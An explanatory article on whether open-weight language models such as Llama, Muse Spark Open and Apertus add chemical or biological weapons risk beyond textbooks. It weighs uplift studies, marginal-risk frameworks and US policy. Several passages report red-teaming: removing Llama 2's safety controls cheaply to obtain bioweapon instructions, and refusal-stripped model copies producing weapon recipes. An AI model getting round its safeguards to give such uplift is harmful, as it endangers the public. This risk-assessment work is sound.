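# Do open-weight language models add anything to what textbooks already teach? The marginal-risk argument and its critics

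## The textbook claim and the terms of the dispute

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models made such releases widely known in 2023, and people have argued since then about whether open-weight models make it easier to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Defenders of open release say the models give a would-be weapon maker nothing that a textbook or web search does not. Critics reply that most people can make little use of a fact in a library book, and that more people can act on it if a model can find it, explain it and answer questions about it.

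Tristan Harris and Mark Zuckerberg argued the two positions on 13 September 2023, at an AI forum hosted by four US senators and mostly closed to the press. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and campaigns for the regulation of social media. According to a Washington Post report that the Press Herald reprinted, he said that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the altered model had then produced instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, retorted that anyone can find that information on the internet. The report relies on two people who spoke anonymously about the closed meeting, and it does not establish whether the instructions were correct. Meta declined to comment.

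The textbook argument does not appear in Zuckerberg's prepared statement, which Meta published as *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). He gave other grounds for openness: American companies should set the technical standard, developers can build in safeguards, outside scrutiny finds flaws, and wide access spreads opportunity. He added that Meta would reconsider if AI systems came close to superintelligence. So the textbook claim came up as an answer to an objection, and someone can give it up and still favour open release for its benefits.

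### Open weights and closed services

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own hardware without being monitored. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and users send their text to the developer's service, which can refuse a request, record it, or cut the user off.

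News reports often call open-weight models "open source", a term with stricter requirements. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, points out that Meta's newest open-weight model has an acceptable-use policy that binds its users, and that this alone disqualifies it as open-source software. The licence hardly matters to the question of weapons, because its terms will not deter a person planning a mass killing.

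*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open weights apart. More people have access to the model, they can customise it more deeply, and they can run and adapt it locally. The developer cannot take the weights back after release, and cannot monitor or moderate what people do with them. The paper attributes benefits to the same properties, such as independent research on the model and competition with the largest firms.

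Open and closed models are easiest to confuse when it comes to safeguards, because those of closed models can also be defeated. People find wordings that get past a refusal, and some services let customers retrain a model in ways that weaken its safety training. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded in *Public Safety* (2024) that the developer of a closed model can respond, for example by screening what users send, but that such measures do not work reliably once the weights are released. Removing the safeguards is also cheap compared with building a model. The technology news site The Decoder put the cost of training the largest Llama 2 model at about $5 million, and the cost of one modification that removed its safeguards at $200. The difference in how hard the safeguards are to defeat is therefore one of degree, while the difference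 in the developer's ability to monitor use and recall the model is close to absolute.

Llama became the usual example partly by accident. In February 2023 Meta offered the first version to approved researchers only, but within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before the release. They noted that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, complied when asked for a note in which the writer poses as someone's son and begs for money. They were mostly worried about misuse such as spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and did not mention weapons. The following month Meta made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, as Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg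 just made Meta's A.I. models open source*. By September Meta owned one of the best-known open models in the world, and Zuckerberg could be questioned about it in Washington.

In April 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, which Ars Technica (2026), in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, called a clean break from the Llama line. Meta resumed open releases in August with a small model that runs on a personal computer. Zuckerberg published a long essay alongside it, and its main theme, according to Chan (2026) in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, was the danger of a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI. In October Meta released the weights of a far larger model, Muse Spark Open. Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework,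 according to Chen (2026) in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Lambert judged it the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones. An argument first made about Llama 2 now has to hold for much more capable models from several countries.

### Baselines, uplift and tacit knowledge

Most of the terms in this dispute can be illustrated by a beginner learning to bake a decent loaf of bread. A good book contains all the instructions, but it can't adapt them to the beginner's dough. A search engine turns up hundreds of recipes, some of them contradictory, and the beginner has to know what to search for and whom to trust. A patient teacher may know nothing beyond what is in the book, but can ask how the dough looks, guess that the kitchen is cold, and say to wait another hour.

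*Uplift* is how much better people perform with some form of help than similar people perform without it. Suppose 20 of 100 beginners produce a good loaf from the book alone, and 30 of 100 do so with the teacher. The uplift is ten percentage points. Researchers often report the same result as a *risk ratio*, the success rate with help divided by the rate without it, which here is 1.5.

The *baseline* is whatever the help is compared with, and changing it can change the answer completely. A new teacher adds a good deal compared with a book, but nothing if an equally good teacher already lives next door. For an open-weight model, possible baselines include textbooks, web search, closed models and the open models that people have already downloaded.

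A *novice* is a person with little or no training in the relevant science, but each study sets its own limit on how much training a novice can have. Someone who has never cooked and someone who cooks every night but has never made bread are both novices at baking, but they will not do equally well.

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain by practice or from other practitioners and that written instructions do not convey. Experienced bakers can tell by touch when to stop kneading, but a beginner who reads their instruction to knead "until smooth and elastic" can still stop too early. A teacher at the same table can pass on some of this know-how, while one who communicates only by text can pass on less, though perhaps more than a book.

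*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond what exists without it. If the town worries about kitchen fires, the marginal risk of the new teacher is the number of extra fires, not the number of fires in kitchens where the teacher has given lessons. Kapoor and colleagues measure the marginal risk of open models against "closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies". A model can add much to what web search offers and almost nothing to what a closed model offers, so two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about its marginal risk if they choose different baselines. Kapoor and colleagues also give a six-step framework for assessing risk. One of its examples, which is close to Zuckerberg's retort, is an open model that provides biological information available on Wikipedia and so merely duplicates an existing risk.

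### Three meanings of "nothing beyond textbooks"

The phrase covers at least three different claims, and evidence that bears on one may leave the others untouched.

| Claim | Meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Content claim | The model holds no dangerous facts absent from public sources | A correct and dangerous answer that nobody can trace to, or work out from, public material |
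| Effort claim | The model makes those facts no easier to find, understand or apply | People with the model outperforming similar people who have only the baseline |
| Harm claim | Releasing the model does not raise the expected amount of harm | Good reason to expect more attacks, or worse ones, than without the release |

Zuckerberg's reported reply to Harris is a content claim, and it is plausible for language models, which learn largely from published text. It is weaker for biological design tools, which are models that work on DNA or proteins instead of prose. NTIA said these tools can create new information, whereas language models mostly pass on what is already available. The agency also singled out future language models trained on confidential or specially selected data.

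The content claim can be true while the effort claim is false, as with the baking teacher who learned everything from the book, or any good schoolteacher. Researchers who tested Llama 2 in 2023 had already made this argument. In their exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 17 people played would-be bioterrorists and questioned the model with and without its safeguards. The Decoder reported that the researchers did not dispute that the information was public. They argued that the model made complicated public material more accessible and could act as a tutor, for example by summarising scientific papers and suggesting what to search for. The argument is reasonable, but the exercise was poorly suited to proving it, because without a group that had only a search engine it could not measure uplift over the web.

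Opinion on the effort claim has also shifted as models have improved. In 2024 NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on such tasks over what was on the internet. Two years later Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* assessed that model's chemical and biological capabilities as likely to reach the company's "high risk" category before safeguards. This rating does not measure uplift, and Meta released the model as a closed service with safeguards. Even so, Meta, whose chief executive had offered the textbook reply, now judged that one of its own models needed protections in this area. The rating before safeguards is the relevant one for open weights, because users can modify the weights and try to remove the safeguards.

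The effort claim can be false while the harm claim is true. The model may help people plan, but a closed model or an older open one may already give the same help, so one more release changes nothing. The people it helps may still be unable to get the materials or do the practical work, and very few people may want to carry out such an attack. The release may also help defenders as much as attackers. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to count existing defences, and new ones that people could build in response, before they call a risk marginal.

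Expected harm is the number of people who try, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a success does. Suppose, with invented figures, that one would-be attacker in five can form a workable plan, and that one in a thousand of those can manage everything that follows. The chance of success is then 1 in 5,000. If a model doubles the share who can plan, the chance becomes 1 in 2,500. The later obstacles keep both chances small, but the second is still twice the first. Pointing to other barriers therefore does not establish the harm claim, unless those barriers are close to absolute for the people the model helps. The barriers may well be higher for those people than for others, since someone who needs a model to understand a plan is probably also worse at carrying it out. In that case the chance of success would less than double, and experiments would be needed to measure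 the actual increase.

### What stands between knowing and doing

The gap between a correct description and a working weapon varies between sciences. NTIA observed that design information may not be the highest barrier, because someone has to physically make the pathogen, toxin or chemical agent, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. It asked for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to be treated separately.

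In nuclear physics the main obstacle is obtaining the materials. University textbooks have covered the basic principles for decades, but the essential materials are scarce, governments guard them, and producing them takes industrial plant on a scale that few organisations other than states can afford. A better explanation of the physics does little about any of that. In chemistry the obstacles are more evenly spread across controls on certain substances, access to suitable equipment, and the skill to handle dangerous reactions safely. Biology depends most on practised skill. Much of the equipment is ordinary in research laboratories, but routine procedures fail for reasons that experienced workers recognise and beginners do not. A tutor is good at explaining what has gone wrong, so the effort claim is harder to defend in biology than in nuclear physics.

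## The case that open models add nothing to textbooks

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the textbook argument at more length than Zuckerberg did. In January 2024 TIME asked him about the concern that open release could give powerful tools to people who would misuse them. He replied that current language models cannot invent new things and roughly repeat the public data they learned from, "which means you can get it from Google". He cited a new study by RAND, an American research institute, which had compared groups planning an imaginary biological attack with and without a model. LeCun said the study showed that models do not make the task easier. RAND found only that the groups with a model did not score significantly higher, which is a weaker result because a small study can miss a real difference.

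Part of this case comes from LeCun's testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023, recorded in *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said that open language models had been available for three years and that "the harm has not materialized so far". He also said, while discussing military uses, that such models cannot plan, and only retrieve plans from their training data and adapt them to the situation. Another witness, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, immediately disagreed. Jensen thought that many people underestimate how much retrieving knowledge and talking a problem over contribute to real military planning. He was talking about officers, but his objection also applies to terrorists, because a system that only finds and adapts what others have written can still save its user a great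 deal of work.

Neither LeCun nor Zuckerberg extended the argument to every model. LeCun told the senators that not every model can or should be open, and told TIME that "future systems are a different story". Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. LeCun worried more about closed AI. In March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power in proprietary systems "a much bigger danger than everything else". He was no more alarmed in 2026, when he told the VivaTech trade fair that email brought spam and scams and people fixed those too, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* recounts. The comparison suits harms that come in large numbers and leave time for trial and error, but it is less reassuring about an attack that might kill thousands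 of people the first time.

### The argument in four steps

Advocates of open release rarely write the whole argument out. Assembled from their statements, it has four steps, which support different claims.

| Step | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn from public text | Content claim | Whether a model can combine public facts into something nobody has written down |
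| A determined person can get the same text | Content claim, and the effort claim for people who can already search and read the literature | Whether a model helps people who cannot |
| Lack of information rarely stops an attacker | Harm claim | Whether a model also helps with the other obstacles |
| Restricting open models costs much and prevents little | None directly; it adds an estimate of benefits to the harm claim | How large the benefits are, and how bad the worst attack could be |

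LeCun's remark that models cannot invent new things described the systems of early 2024 and may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. The other premises have support from people with no particular stake in open release. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that scientific novices can learn basic concepts, techniques and experimental protocols online, because these are the foundations of the subject and many institutions teach them. It adds that producing a biological agent also takes laboratory experience, which many of those courses do not provide. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that people have rarely turned scientific theory into an actual biological weapon.

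### Two tests for a dangerous model

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in late 2023, turns the two middle steps of the argument into tests. It argues that anyone who wants to ban open models because of biological weapons should be able to pass both.

- The *Principle of Substitution* asks for evidence that models can or will provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, for example from the internet, textbooks or videos.
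- The *Blocker Principle* asks for evidence that the lack of this information is a significant obstacle to making the weapon.

Someone who wants to make a violin can already find good manuals and videos by violin makers of every stage, so a model that describes the stages adds little. The main obstacles are getting seasoned wood and tools and spending years practicing carving, which is why most people who own a manual never make a playable instrument. The model therefore makes no important difference on either test, and taking it away would prevent hardly any violins from being made.

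Tax refunds are different because the obstacle is clearly a lack of information. The rules are public but scattered through tedious guidance, and many people miss out only because they don't understand what they may claim. Once they do, they can fill in a form and receive the money. Whether a model provides anything that people cannot "easily" get elsewhere depends on how much effort still counts as easy.

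The essay argues that the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is material rather than knowledge, so governments can control refined uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. For biological weapons, it suggests several possible main obstacles, including access to materials, production in quantity and the need for testing. The case is less clear for these weapons, because a model might help with some of the practical stages too.

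The word "easily" makes the Principle of Substitution more demanding than LeCun's remark about Google. People must be able to replace the model with another source with "only a little inconvenience", as the essay puts it, so the existence of the same facts elsewhere is not enough. The essay's evidence that people can do this is thin. After a handful of Google searches, its author concludes that even a non-expert could easily find most of the alarming material in one well-known experiment. Those searches show that the pages exist and that an informed writer can find them, but a novice would also have to know which pages to trust and what they mean.

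The essay makes a stronger case when it examines the other side's evidence. It traces every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The most relevant citations fell into two groups, one of which led to statements by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. After biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning those models, the company concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but growing fast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, contradicted the textbook claim in testimony to Congress. He said that certain steps in causing biological harm involve knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and that models could already fill in some of them, though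 incompletely and unreliably. The essay objects that outsiders cannot see the data behind any of these statements.

Other citations led to an experiment in which three groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to look into causing a pandemic. No group used a search engine alone, so the experiment could not show that the chatbots had added anything. The essay makes the same criticism of the later exercise with Llama 2 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The criticism was correct and damaging, because policy papers kept citing the student experiment as if it had measured an advantage over the web. But a badly designed experiment leaves open whether chatbots add anything. The essay calls the company statements "more than zero evidence", which is too little to base a policy on.

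Some readers who replied to the essay thought it had argued against the wrong claim. The policy paper states in a footnote that it does not claim existing models are too risky, and it asks developers to assess each new model before releasing it. One reader who favours open source called the claim that AI is no use for making biological weapons "ultimately a losing argument". This reader wrote that AI is becoming more helpful at many things, and that there is no particular reason to expect biological weapons to be an exception.

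### The research literature in 2024

The scholarly version of the argument is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues. Its thirteen authors come from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including Cohere and Mistral, which have both released model weights. They examined two ways AI might increase biological risk: language models could give people information and help them plan, and specialised biological tools could help them design something new.

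Peppin and colleagues found four studies of language models. One was the student experiment without a comparison group. The other three compared access to a model with access to the internet. Two, by RAND and OpenAI, found no statistically significant uplift. The third, Anthropic's test of Claude 3, reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to tell whether it was significant. The caption to the review's table lists all three results as non-significant, a stronger claim than the table's entry for Claude 3 supports. Peppin and colleagues also note that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies, and they describe the whole field as immature, with small samples and patchy reporting.

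They concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet alone. This is a better argument than LeCun's because it rests on comparisons between people who had a model and people who did not. A US government commission on biotechnology, which Peppin and colleagues quote in support, drew its conclusion about harm directly from a claim about content. In January 2024 it stated that language models do not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon because they "do not provide new information" beyond the internet.

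The review's other main point is about the "biorisk chain", the steps an attacker must take to get from an intention to a design, then to a physical product, and then through production and testing to release. Information matters most near the beginning. The later stages require specialist training, a well-equipped laboratory and the right materials, and the review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had traced the effect of a model's information through the later stages, so nobody had shown whether a model would help there. They recommended studying the whole chain and paying more attention to models built for biology than to general-purpose ones. Air Street Press, an investor's publication, similarly argues that Llama is unlikely to do much damage and that a fixation on language models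 may distract from specialist design tools.

The review's conclusion is more dated than its reasoning because the studies it covers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and older models. The review states that more capable models might give a different result.

### The Apertus tests

The developers of Apertus, a newer model, reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Apertus comes from a group of Swiss public institutions led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. The group publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes how the developers checked before release whether two new versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, would help with weapons.

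The threat model is a moderately sophisticated attacker who wants to make a weapon at home and asks the language model how. It covers chemical, radiological and explosive weapons. It leaves out biological and nuclear weapons, on the grounds that the former need specialised equipment and the components of the latter are very hard to procure and assemble. Testers put selected requests to the models by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, sometimes playing a malicious user who feigns innocent interest over several conversations. They also tested copies of the models with the refusals removed, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. They judged first whether an answer was useful, and then whether it increased the risk compared with what a shallow web search turns up. A Swiss federal laboratory in Spiez that works on protection against such weapons got early access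 for its own evaluation.

The copies without refusals produced realistic-looking recipes. In the cases examined, none contained enough information to build the weapon at home from the recipe alone, and none added anything to what is on the web. Xu and colleagues judged the models safe to release.

The tests are good but limited evidence for the content claim. The testers did not rely on refusals, and they used a modest standard of comparison, so they had a fair chance of finding anything unusual in the model's output. Outsiders can't easily check the details, because the team keeps its test criteria private in case they help an attacker. The tests provide almost no evidence about the effort claim, because they compared texts with texts and no novices tried to accomplish anything with or without the model. By leaving out biology, the testers also assumed the Blocker Principle instead of testing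 it in the field where people disagree about it most.

The result also does not carry over to larger models. Xu and colleagues state that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its training to refuse. Their figures support this. In a standard test, the smaller model complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% when the request used wording that people had devised to get past refusals. They also say that tests on biological and nuclear weapons are important for frontier models, the most capable ones, but not a primary concern for a medium-sized model like theirs. This position is narrower than the textbook claim because it is only that a particular model is too weak to matter, which may not be true of the next one.

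### The missing step and the physical barriers

The argument that releasing a model adds no danger because the same facts are public depends on the effort claim, and the four steps support that claim only for people who can already search and read the literature. Framing the argument around a determined person hides this gap, because a model makes the least difference to such a person. A trained microbiologist with time and a university library may well need no help from Llama. The library is much less useful to someone who cannot follow the papers in it, and far more people are in that position.

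Defenders can drop the effort claim and still argue that, even if a model makes the science easier to grasp, physical obstacles will stop nearly everyone it helps. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, expects a lack of hands-on knowledge, resources and equipment to hinder AI-enabled biotechnology for most people and organisations. LeCun told TIME that most human knowledge is not expressed in text and that language models have no access to it. He was talking about the common sense that infants pick up, but a defender could also argue that a model that learns from text has not learned laboratory skills that practitioners have never written down.

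*Propaganda or Science* argues that if lack of knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty of making an effective weapon, and other obstacles make up the rest, a model can remove at most that 0.1%. The figures are hypothetical, and how much they prove depends on what a share of the difficulty means. If difficulty means the total effort required, removing 0.1% of it saves 0.1% of the effort. But an attack is more like a series of hurdles, each of which stops some of the people who reach it. Suppose one person in a million gets past a thousand equally hard hurdles. Each hurdle is then 0.1% of the difficulty, and removing one raises the chance of success by only 1.4%, so the essay's conclusion holds on this reading too.

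The physical-barriers answer fails quickly as information's share of the difficulty grows. Suppose there are ten equally hard hurdles and a one-in-a-million chance of clearing them all, so that each lets about one person in four through. If a model removes only the information hurdle, a tenth of the difficulty, the chance of success quadruples to about four in a million. The answer therefore works only if information is a very small part of the difficulty and the model does not help with any of the other hurdles. For the size of information's share, the essay relies on a paper by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who argued that developing a working weapon is far harder than acquiring the basic knowledge. That supports the view that the share is small, but does not establish anything like 0.1%.

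### What a restriction would cost

Even a real increase in risk would not settle what governments should do, because open models also do good. When the Llama 2 exercise came out, The Decoder reported that LeCun's main objection to restricting open models was that regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few corporations. The essay argues by comparing lives lost with lives saved. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the essay argues that even a hundred such attacks could be worth accepting if open AI hastened cures for several cancers.

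One reader thought the anthrax letters were a misleading benchmark, because a pandemic can kill vastly more people and biosecurity specialists worry mostly about extreme cases. The same reader doubted that the benefits could be separated from the risks, since a model that could help substantially with curing cancer would probably also help substantially with biological weapons. If so, a defender of open models cannot credit them with great medical benefits while treating their contribution to weapons as negligible.

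The essay also imagines that nobody invented effective web search until 2020. Worried researchers could then warn that Google lets people quickly judge whether a dangerous idea is feasible and saves them from searching printed journals. They would be right, but most people would still not want to outlaw search engines. The example is a good reply to the argument that making information more convenient is reason enough for a ban. It does not support the effort claim, however, because it works only if search made dangerous information easier to find. A search engine also resembles a closed model in one important respect, since the company that runs it can remove results.

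The reader who called the weapons argument a losing one would instead defend open models by comparing them to paper and electric light, which are also useful in a weapons laboratory but which nobody proposes to ban. Evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons more than it helps them do things in general would change this reader's mind. Another reader replied that the comparison should be between attackers and defenders, because a technology that speeds up all work equally could still be dangerous if one successful attack does more damage than many successful defences can prevent.

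## The case for counting only added risk that has been shown

Some supporters of open release argue that anyone who calls a release dangerous has to show how much danger it adds, and that governments should not restrict open models until someone has. They do not claim that open models add nothing to what textbooks teach. A study showing that a model greatly helps novices would therefore damage LeCun's argument but not theirs, because they would count the result as evidence of added risk.

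Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors set out the fullest version of this view in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most worked at universities and non-profits, but some worked for companies with a stake in open release, including Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. They think people disagree about open models partly because researchers examine different parts of the problem without saying so. For example, one researcher finds that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, another finds the same information on the internet, and they reach opposite conclusions even though both findings can be true.

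### Six steps, applied to a chemical hazard

The framework adapts threat modelling, a practice from computer security in which analysts list who might attack a system, how they would do it and what obstacles they would face. Kapoor and colleagues apply it to two examples, software flaws and faked sexual images. The same steps can also apply to an untrained person who asks an open model for help making a poison to hurt people.

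The analyst first identifies who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. The person might be an adult with only school chemistry, little money and no accomplices. Records of past cases would show whether such people exist, what they tried and where they failed. The analyst would assess a trained chemist or a government separately, because a model may give them little that they lack.

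The next step is to estimate the existing risk, which is how much harm untrained people do without open models. Court records, police files and hospital data could show how often they attempt such harm and how often anyone is hurt. There are probably few cases, so the estimate will be rough.

The third step is to assess existing defences. Some countries control the sale of certain substances, some sellers report odd purchases, and hospitals treat people who have been exposed. NTIA also lists legal prohibitions and the difficulty of obtaining materials among the factors that determine how serious the threat is. The analyst needs to know how well these defences work against someone who already has correct instructions, because a control on materials stops that person whether the instructions came from a book or a model.

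The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk. The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigns untrained people to use an open model with its safeguards removed, web search alone, or a closed model with its safeguards on. All would attempt a harmless task similar in difficulty to the harmful one. The closed-model group matters because people also get past the safeguards of closed models, so Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those models are safer.

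The fifth step is to assess how easy it is to defend against any risk the release adds. Sellers might tighten their checks, and poison centres might use the same models to advise doctors faster. Evidence would include the cost of each measure, the time needed to introduce it, and trials showing that it works.

Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. In the chemical case, the harmless task may be easier or harder than the real one, the next model may be much better, and nobody knows how many people would try if they thought they could succeed. To make the analysis useful, the analyst would also say which assumptions, if wrong, would change the verdict.

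Invented figures show how the steps fit together. Suppose a country has ten serious attempts a year and one in ten injures someone, so the existing risk is one harmful attack a year. An open model then raises the success rate to 15% and leads two more people to try. Twelve attempts at 15% make 1.8 harmful attacks, so the release adds 0.8. If sellers respond with checks that stop a third of these attacks, the total falls to 1.2, and the release seems to add only 0.2. But if sellers would have introduced the checks anyway, the original one attack would have fallen to about 0.67, and the release still adds about 0.53. The fifth step can therefore make a release look safer than it is, unless the analyst asks whether sellers would have introduced the checks without the release.

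### How seven earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it covered each step fully, partly or not at all. Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Four did not cover evidence of marginal risk at all, the step that most directly concerns the textbook claim.

| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | Reason for the score |
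|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | None | No analysis of whether open models defeat the protections in email services and operating systems |
| Malicious software | None | No comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Evidence that writing gets cheaper, but not that it persuades people or gets past platforms' defences |
| Biological weapons | None | No comparison with information on the internet |
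| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Little direct comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Sexual images of people without their consent | Partial | Evidence that open models drive the growth of such services, but no comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse images | Full | Evidence that most AI-generated images came from one openly released family of models |

The biological study is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exercise with Llama 2. It got full marks only for identifying the threat, which was that untrained people could obtain and create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. It got partial marks for existing defences because the researchers mentioned the small number of people with the necessary skills and the immunity left by past outbreaks, but not controls on materials and equipment. The other four steps were missing. The researchers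 did not analyse how someone might attempt bioterrorism without a model, and gave no evidence for their claims about the safeguards of closed models. They also proposed legal liability and insurance as defences without evidence that either would work, and did not examine their own assumptions.

Even so, the MIT researchers had concluded that preventing the spread of model weights appeared necessary to avoid mass harm. In a summary for a general audience, five researchers who co-wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* called the exercise a cautionary tale and contrasted it with the RAND and OpenAI studies.

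The low scores support a limited conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study fails, on its own, to show that open models add risk, but is not necessarily flawed. They picked the studies themselves, one for each topic, so the scores describe seven papers, not the whole literature. They also did not score any published argument that open models are safe. LeCun's remark about Google would have scored poorly, since he did not say who the attacker was, what stops such people now, or how much easier a model makes the work.

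The framework does not favour open models in every case. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for faked sexual images. People had been making such images with Photoshop for years, so open models did not make them newly possible. They counted the risk as added because users could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the adapted version, people with no special skill could use it. By the same reasoning, the content claim is not enough to establish the harm claim. The framework also requires evidence about the effort claim.

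### The US government's position

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on the risks and benefits of open weights. NTIA, the agency responsible, asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in July.

NTIA also based its analysis on marginal risk, and set three conditions for a risk to count:

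- Open models must create more of it than closed models do.
- Large general-purpose AI models must create more of it than smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
- Future open models must add it to the risk from those already released.

A risk that open and closed models create equally fails this test, however large it is. The agency chose such a strict test because it did not want to restrict open models more heavily than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that releasing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems already exist.

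NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting and promoting openness. It found too little evidence to determine definitively that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor them and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

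The monitoring was to have three parts. The government would collect evidence through research and, where appropriate, compulsory audits. It would compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance, and measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Then it would act, if necessary by restricting access. The catch-up time matters because NTIA expected open models to match the leading closed models within months or years, so tests of closed models could give early warning of what open models would soon be able to do.

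US policy has since become more favourable to open models. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his new term in January 2025, according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026). His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for "leading open models founded on American values", as quoted by FedScoop. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

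On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a voluntary system for giving the government access to the most capable models before release. Developers can give officials up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not mention chemical or biological weapons, and it states that the section on this system does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

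*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the system would leave out open models. Fortune (2026) heard the same from people familiar with the process, while sources told the Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that officials could add open models later. The government has therefore followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights. But if these reports are right, its main new testing programme will not provide the evidence about open models that NTIA wanted. Even if it included open models, a test of hacking ability would reveal little about chemistry.

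The restrictions that US policymakers discussed in 2026 concerned China more than the risk of novices making weapons. In July a White House official did not rule out executive action on China-related concerns about open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Later that month Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter in favour of open weights while the government weighed a ban on Chinese models, Tom's Hardware reported. The matter was still unresolved in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs among their benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

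### Limits that the authors admit

Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk, and it leaves out what society loses if the developer keeps the model closed.

The framework also covers only known kinds of misuse, because an analyst has to name a threat before taking any of the other steps. This gap is more serious for open-weight models, because a developer who discovers a new kind of misuse after release cannot withdraw the model. The paper adds that even a good analysis will not make developers, social media companies and websites that share models work together on a defence.

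### Who has to prove what

The main objection to this view is that people easily take the absence of a demonstrated risk as proof that there is none, as LeCun did with the RAND study. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the related mistake of treating a small added risk today as proof that the risk will stay small as models improve.

The difference is large when the harm is rare. In the invented example above, an open model raised the number of harmful attacks from 1 a year to 1.8. If analysts counted attacks over five years, they would expect five without the model, and by the usual statistical standard they would need to see at least ten to call the increase real. With the model they would expect nine, and would have only about a 41% chance of seeing ten or more. They would probably report no significant increase, even though the model had raised the number of attacks by 80%. Experiments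 can give an answer sooner and without any victims, but small ones also miss real effects.

When the evidence is this thin, putting the burden of proof on critics would let developers release almost anything, while putting it on developers would stop almost every release. NTIA recognised part of this problem when it warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models, when a restriction would do the least good.

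Critics can add that releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one, because only the delay can be reversed. Suppose that delaying a model does 1 unit of harm to society, and that releasing it does 100 if it turns out to be dangerous. Delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, which is far less than proof. Counting only demonstrated risks would mean treating even a 5% chance as zero and releasing the model.

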